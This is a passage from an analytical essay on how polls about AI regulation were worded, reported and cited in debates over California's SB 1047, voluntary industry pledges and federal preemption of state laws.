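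Garrison Lovely, who obtained the wording for The American Prospect, noted that the bill applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on training a model, which excludes most small startups. Wiener called the question "manipulative" and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that the language about penalties came from the bill. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told Lovely that AIPI's wording was much fairer, though its choice of arguments was debatable.

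For the joint poll, Colson worked with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed SB 1047. According to the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the two wrote the questions together after criticism of earlier polls. The main question listed the bill's provisions, including audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. The opponents' case came before the supporters' and was more serious than in July. Their argument was that the bill could harm open-source AI, which anyone can use and modify, and so concentrate power in a few companies.

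AIPI asked 1,018 likely California voters these questions on 13 and 14 September. Of those polled, 62% supported the bill, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The table compares these results with the other polls. A dash marks a figure that The American Prospect did not give.

| Who was behind the poll | Date in 2024 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
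| Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill | May | 77% | – |
| AIPI | 9 July | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | Early August | 65% | 25% |
| Bold Decision, promoted by the Chamber | 9–12 August | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI | Late August | 70% | – |
| AIPI and Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 62% | 25% |

Support on the jointly written question was 62%, well within the range of AIPI's own polls and 34 points above the Chamber's. If AIPI's wording had produced most of the support, Ball's involvement should have lowered it much further. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter of the bill called the poll an "adversarial collaboration" and treated its result as the fair measure of opinion.

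Ball's arguments may still have increased agreement with the bill's opponents. In July, when AIPI asked whose arguments people agreed with more, 57% chose the supporters and 16% the opponents. In September, the split was 54% to 28%. AIPI's earlier wording may have made the opposition look weaker than it was, but two months of public campaigning against the bill could also explain the change.

Support also depended on what else voters heard. When the joint poll named prominent people and groups on each side, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents, who included Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker. If Congress did nothing, 47% wanted California to lead, while 34% thought only the federal government should regulate AI. The Chamber's poll had found 51% for federal policy and 25% for state policy, but it did not mention that Congress might do nothing.

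These opinions were not very firm. In AIPI's July poll, 59% supported SB 1047, but only 47% wanted their state legislators to vote for it, with 38% unsure. In the same poll, 47% said a legislator's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, two weeks after the joint poll.

The joint poll is good evidence that AIPI did not manufacture support for SB 1047. It is weaker evidence about AIPI's national polls, since Ball did not help write them. It also didn't have voters choose between the bill and voluntary promises. Wiener often pointed out that every leading AI company had already made voluntary safety commitments, but the main questions in AIPI's July poll, the Chamber's poll and the joint poll all omitted this. Mentioning the commitments might have lowered support for the bill, as voluntary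 programs lowered support for strict rules in Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's experiments, or raised it by making the bill look less demanding.

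## How campaigners and lawmakers used the polls

Campaigners were using polls to argue against self-regulation before the companies made any pledges. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, released one on 4 May 2023, the day AI executives met officials at the White House. The companies announced their pledges eleven weeks later, so the poll can't show what people thought of them.

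### Tech Oversight's "2-to-1" poll

The polling company Change Research surveyed 1,208 registered voters online from 28 April to 2 May. Its first question asked who should be the driving force behind AI policies and regulations. According to Tech Oversight Project's *Nationwide Survey* (2023), 41% chose Congress, 20% chose technology companies and 39% were not sure. The ratio in the title of Tech Oversight Project's press release, *By 2-to-1 margin, voters nationwide want Congress to regulate AI*, is therefore accurate, but Congress fell short of a majority, and nearly as many people were unsure as chose it.

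Each answer included an argument for it. The argument for Congress was that it represents the public interest, in contrast to "the profit motives of technology companies". The argument for companies was their expertise, with no criticism of Congress, such as its slowness or its exposure to lobbyists. Criticizing only one side probably helped Congress, though there is no way to tell by how much. The company option also had companies driving "policies and regulations", so a voter could choose it and still expect some laws, which means the question wasn't quite a choice between law and self-regulation.

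The second question was more lopsided. Asked to choose between two options, 54% said Congress should act swiftly and regulate AI in a way that "ensures maximum benefit to society with minimal risks", 15% said regulation would stifle innovation and put the United States at a disadvantage, and 31% were not sure. The first option assumes that the regulation works and the second assumes that it fails. Tech Oversight reported that only 15% of Americans believe regulation would stifle innovation, but the poll doesn't show that either, because some of the 54% may have expected regulation to slow innovation and still supported it.

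Tech Oversight also wrote that voters "trust Congress" to administer safeguards, although neither question was about trust. Republicans preferred Congress to the companies by 43% to 17%, but six weeks later Ipsos found that 88% of Republicans did not trust the federal government to regulate AI. The two polls used different samples, and Congress is only one part of the federal government, but most of the Republicans who chose Congress seem to have preferred it to the companies without trusting it.

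Tech Oversight Project promoted the same poll again on 16 May, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its *My worst fear is that we cause significant harm to the world* repeated the "2-to-1" headline and the claim about trust, and reported that Altman had repeatedly told senators Congress needed to act. The poll was a poor fit for the occasion because it set Congress against the companies while the best-known company was asking Congress for rules.

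By 2026 the group was aiming its polls at individual members of Congress. Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) announced a survey of voters in the Massachusetts district of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman working on AI policy with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The group reported that overwhelming majorities opposed her efforts to "weaken" state chatbot laws and existing laws on catastrophic risk. Such a result depends heavily on how the questions describe the proposals, since few voters will have known about them before the survey and Trahan would presumably describe them differently.

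### How 82% became "6-1"

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has circulated several versions of a memo that collects AI polls for use with lawmakers. In an undated version, *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, the group opposed a Republican attempt to override state AI laws through the annual defense bill. The April 2026 version, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, lists two dozen entries. Both versions include AIPI's first poll under the heading "By a 6-1 Margin, Americans Reject Tech Industry Self-Regulation of AI Risks".

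Neither the memo nor the article it links to in The Hill explains the ratio. The heading apparently comes from the question about whether tech executives could be trusted to self-regulate, for which the Washington Examiner reported a split of 82% to 13%. Dividing 82 by 13 gives 6.3, so the ratio is right for that question.

Public Citizen's heading was about rejecting a policy, but the poll question was about trust. When AIPI asked about the policy itself, respondents preferred government regulation by about three to one. Public Citizen could have written "by a 3-1 margin" with much better support, though it may not have seen that result, which AIPI's press releases did not include.

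Public Citizen made stronger claims in its publicity, writing in *Americans Want an Aggressive Crackdown on AI* that voters across party lines had "unanimously rejected" the industry's pitch for self-regulation. Even by the group's own reading of the AIPI poll, about one in seven voters who gave an opinion had not rejected it. A later version, *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, adds that the public rejects the idea that "industry promises alone" should guide deployment. That is probably true, but the memo reports no poll that asked about the industry's promises.

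Public Citizen left the July 2023 Ipsos poll out of every version, although the finding that 71% wanted the pledges made law is the most direct evidence for the group's position. The group may have omitted it because the 48% who trusted the companies would have been awkward beside AIPI's 82%, or it may have overlooked the poll.

The memo is more reliable on the general demand for regulation. Five of its entries come from AIPI, but others come from Gallup, Pew and Quinnipiac, which have no stake in the results. In Pew's April 2025 survey, for example, about six in ten adults were more worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far.

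### The state legislators' 82%

The 82% figure appeared again in May 2025, but for a different question. Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and eight state legislators from seven states wrote a joint letter against it with Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees* that, according to AIPI, 82% of voters supported creating a federal agency to regulate AI. Near the end, they addressed readers who were among "the 82% of Americans who think AI needs oversight". This widened the group from voters to all Americans and replaced support for a federal agency with a much weaker opinion.

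The letter links to AIPI's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, the release for its June 2024 poll. That release has no result on a federal agency, and the only 82% figure in it is the share of voters aged 65 and over who wanted a law requiring AI labs to protect their most powerful models from theft.

The citation is therefore wrong. The most likely explanation is that someone mixed up two results from AIPI's first poll, which AIPI and the newspapers reported side by side: 82% distrusted tech executives and 56% supported an agency. Another of AIPI's many polls might contain a matching figure, but nothing in the letter suggests this. The linked page's main result, 80% support for mandatory safety measures, would have served the letter almost as well.

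A second figure looks doubtful. Gonzalez and colleagues cite Pew's April 2025 survey as finding that 67% doubted government oversight would be sufficient or timely, while Public Citizen puts the figure from the same survey at about six in ten.

Support for a federal agency was weak evidence of support for state laws, since a voter could want a national regulator precisely to avoid fifty different sets of rules. An Echelon Insights poll for Common Sense Media that month, which Public Citizen lists, provided better evidence. It found that nearly three in five likely voters, including half of Republicans, opposed a moratorium on state AI regulation.

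### Gallup's 97%

The highest figure cited in 2026 comes from a September 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. According to Public Citizen, the survey found that 97% of Americans agree that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations.

A statement that nearly everyone agrees with usually rules out very little. The summary doesn't specify who would write the rules or what would happen to a company that broke them, so a company's own safety policy or an industry code would count. Most people probably had laws in mind, but a defender of voluntary standards could sincerely be among the 97% who agreed.

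In the same survey, 80% said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. This included 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. At least 17% of the sample must therefore have wanted some kind of rules but not chosen government rules when the trade-off was slower development.

Even Gallup's 80% may include people who want no new rules, because "maintain" could mean keeping the laws that already exist. Demand Progress, another advocacy group, found that 57% of voters wanted *more* government oversight of AI companies even if it meant slower progress. The samples differ, so the wording may not explain all of the 23-point gap, but asking for additional oversight plainly sets a higher bar. Demand Progress included both figures in the same press release, along with a third result, that 79% wanted companies to prove their systems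 safe before release.

### What members of Congress said in 2023

The lawmakers who criticized the pledges at the time relied much less on polls. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology, opened a hearing on 25 July 2023, four days after the White House announcement. He thanked the president and called the eight commitments "profoundly significant", but also "unspecific and unenforceable" and "only a start", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted a regulatory agency, licenses for companies doing high-risk work and outside testing.

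Blumenthal relied on conversations to gauge public opinion, and the word he kept hearing in Connecticut and elsewhere was "scary". He cited no poll in his opening statement. The hearing record, U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), includes only one miscellaneous submission, a Wall Street Journal article about the workers who clean up ChatGPT. He had few polls to cite, because neither Ipsos nor AIPI had published its summer polls yet.

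That excuse no longer applied when the subcommittee met again on 12 September. Yet the full text in Miller's *Transcript* (2023) shows that no senator or witness cited an opinion poll during the hearing. Blumenthal came closest when he said that fear of AI escaping human control was widely shared, "whether it's fact-based or not".

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the senators that ethical principles were "a poor substitute for laws" because companies have no incentive to give up money for the good of society. He grouped such principles with audits and transparency as "half measures" that were useful but not enough. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said Congress had in effect handed social media over to the biggest companies and shouldn't do the same with AI.

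Hawley also asked Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, why parents should trust the company's chatbot with their children. Smith replied that he wasn't asking for trust, and that this was the reason for a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed. People's distrust of a company supports a law only if the law would make their trust unnecessary. Smith was willing to make that claim about his own company, but many uses of the polls leave it out.

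A Senate Commerce subcommittee met the same afternoon. Its chair, John Hickenlooper, listed the voluntary commitments among several "encouraging steps" but said Congress still had to set rules (U.S. Senate, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The advocacy groups EPIC and Consumer Watchdog also found the pledges inadequate.

### Using the promises as an argument for law

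In July, Blumenthal used the pledges to support the case for legislation. He said the companies' promises on testing and transparency showed that these goals were achievable and would not stifle innovation. Companies that had volunteered to take these steps could not easily object that they were impossible or ruinous.

California state senator Scott Wiener argued for SB 1047, and later for the narrower SB 53, largely on the grounds that the leading developers had already promised to test their models for serious dangers. The law, he argued, would only hold them to that promise. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines for violations.

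SB 1047's supporters used AIPI's polls, but for the separate claim that Californians backed the bill. The argument about promises doesn't need a poll. It depends on what the companies promised and whether the bill asks for the same thing, and anyone can check both by reading the texts. The argument is open to attack on the second point, because a firm may intend to keep a loosely worded promise and still object to letting a state attorney general decide in court whether it has. SB 1047 would have added that risk, so it went further than writing down existing promises. Still, a company that calls such a law a heavy burden gives people reason to ask how seriously it took the promise.

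### The case for voluntary measures

Few people at the 2023 hearings argued that voluntary measures were enough. William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, came closest. He announced that Nvidia was endorsing the White House commitments, and told the Judiciary subcommittee that existing laws already covered many uses of AI. He accepted that high-risk uses might need licenses, but dismissed uncontrollable general AI as "science fiction". He also argued that no country controls a choke point in AI development, and that if American rules made it too hard to build models, the best people would build them elsewhere. He wanted academics and entrepreneurs with a good idea to be able to go ahead "without huge barriers".

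Marsha Blackburn, the senior Republican on the Commerce subcommittee, made a similar case about China, which she said was not slowing down. She said any regulation had to balance safety against "the preservation of an innovative economy". John Kennedy, a Republican on the Judiciary subcommittee, said most senators knew so little about AI that they were nowhere near ready to write a well-designed bill. He preferred small steps, starting with a rule that people must be told when content comes from AI.

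By 2025 the dispute had moved to the states. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, whom Gonzalez and colleagues quote, warned that a "growing patchwork" of state rules could undermine American innovation while the country competed with China. They wanted Congress to override the states. The legislators answered that Congress had no law of its own to replace the state rules, and that compliance would cost trillion-dollar companies very little.

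Campaigners have tried to answer the China argument with polls. Public Citizen cites a 2024 AIPI survey in which 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful, controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful option included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents could choose it for national security reasons. Blackburn also cited national security, but to argue for speed. Polls can't establish whether regulation would drive researchers abroad.

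Supporters of voluntary measures could also use polling besides the California Chamber of Commerce's survey on SB 1047. When Axios first reported AIPI's results, it also cited a February 2023 KPMG study in which confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI was 49% in the United States, compared with 70% in India and 86% in China.
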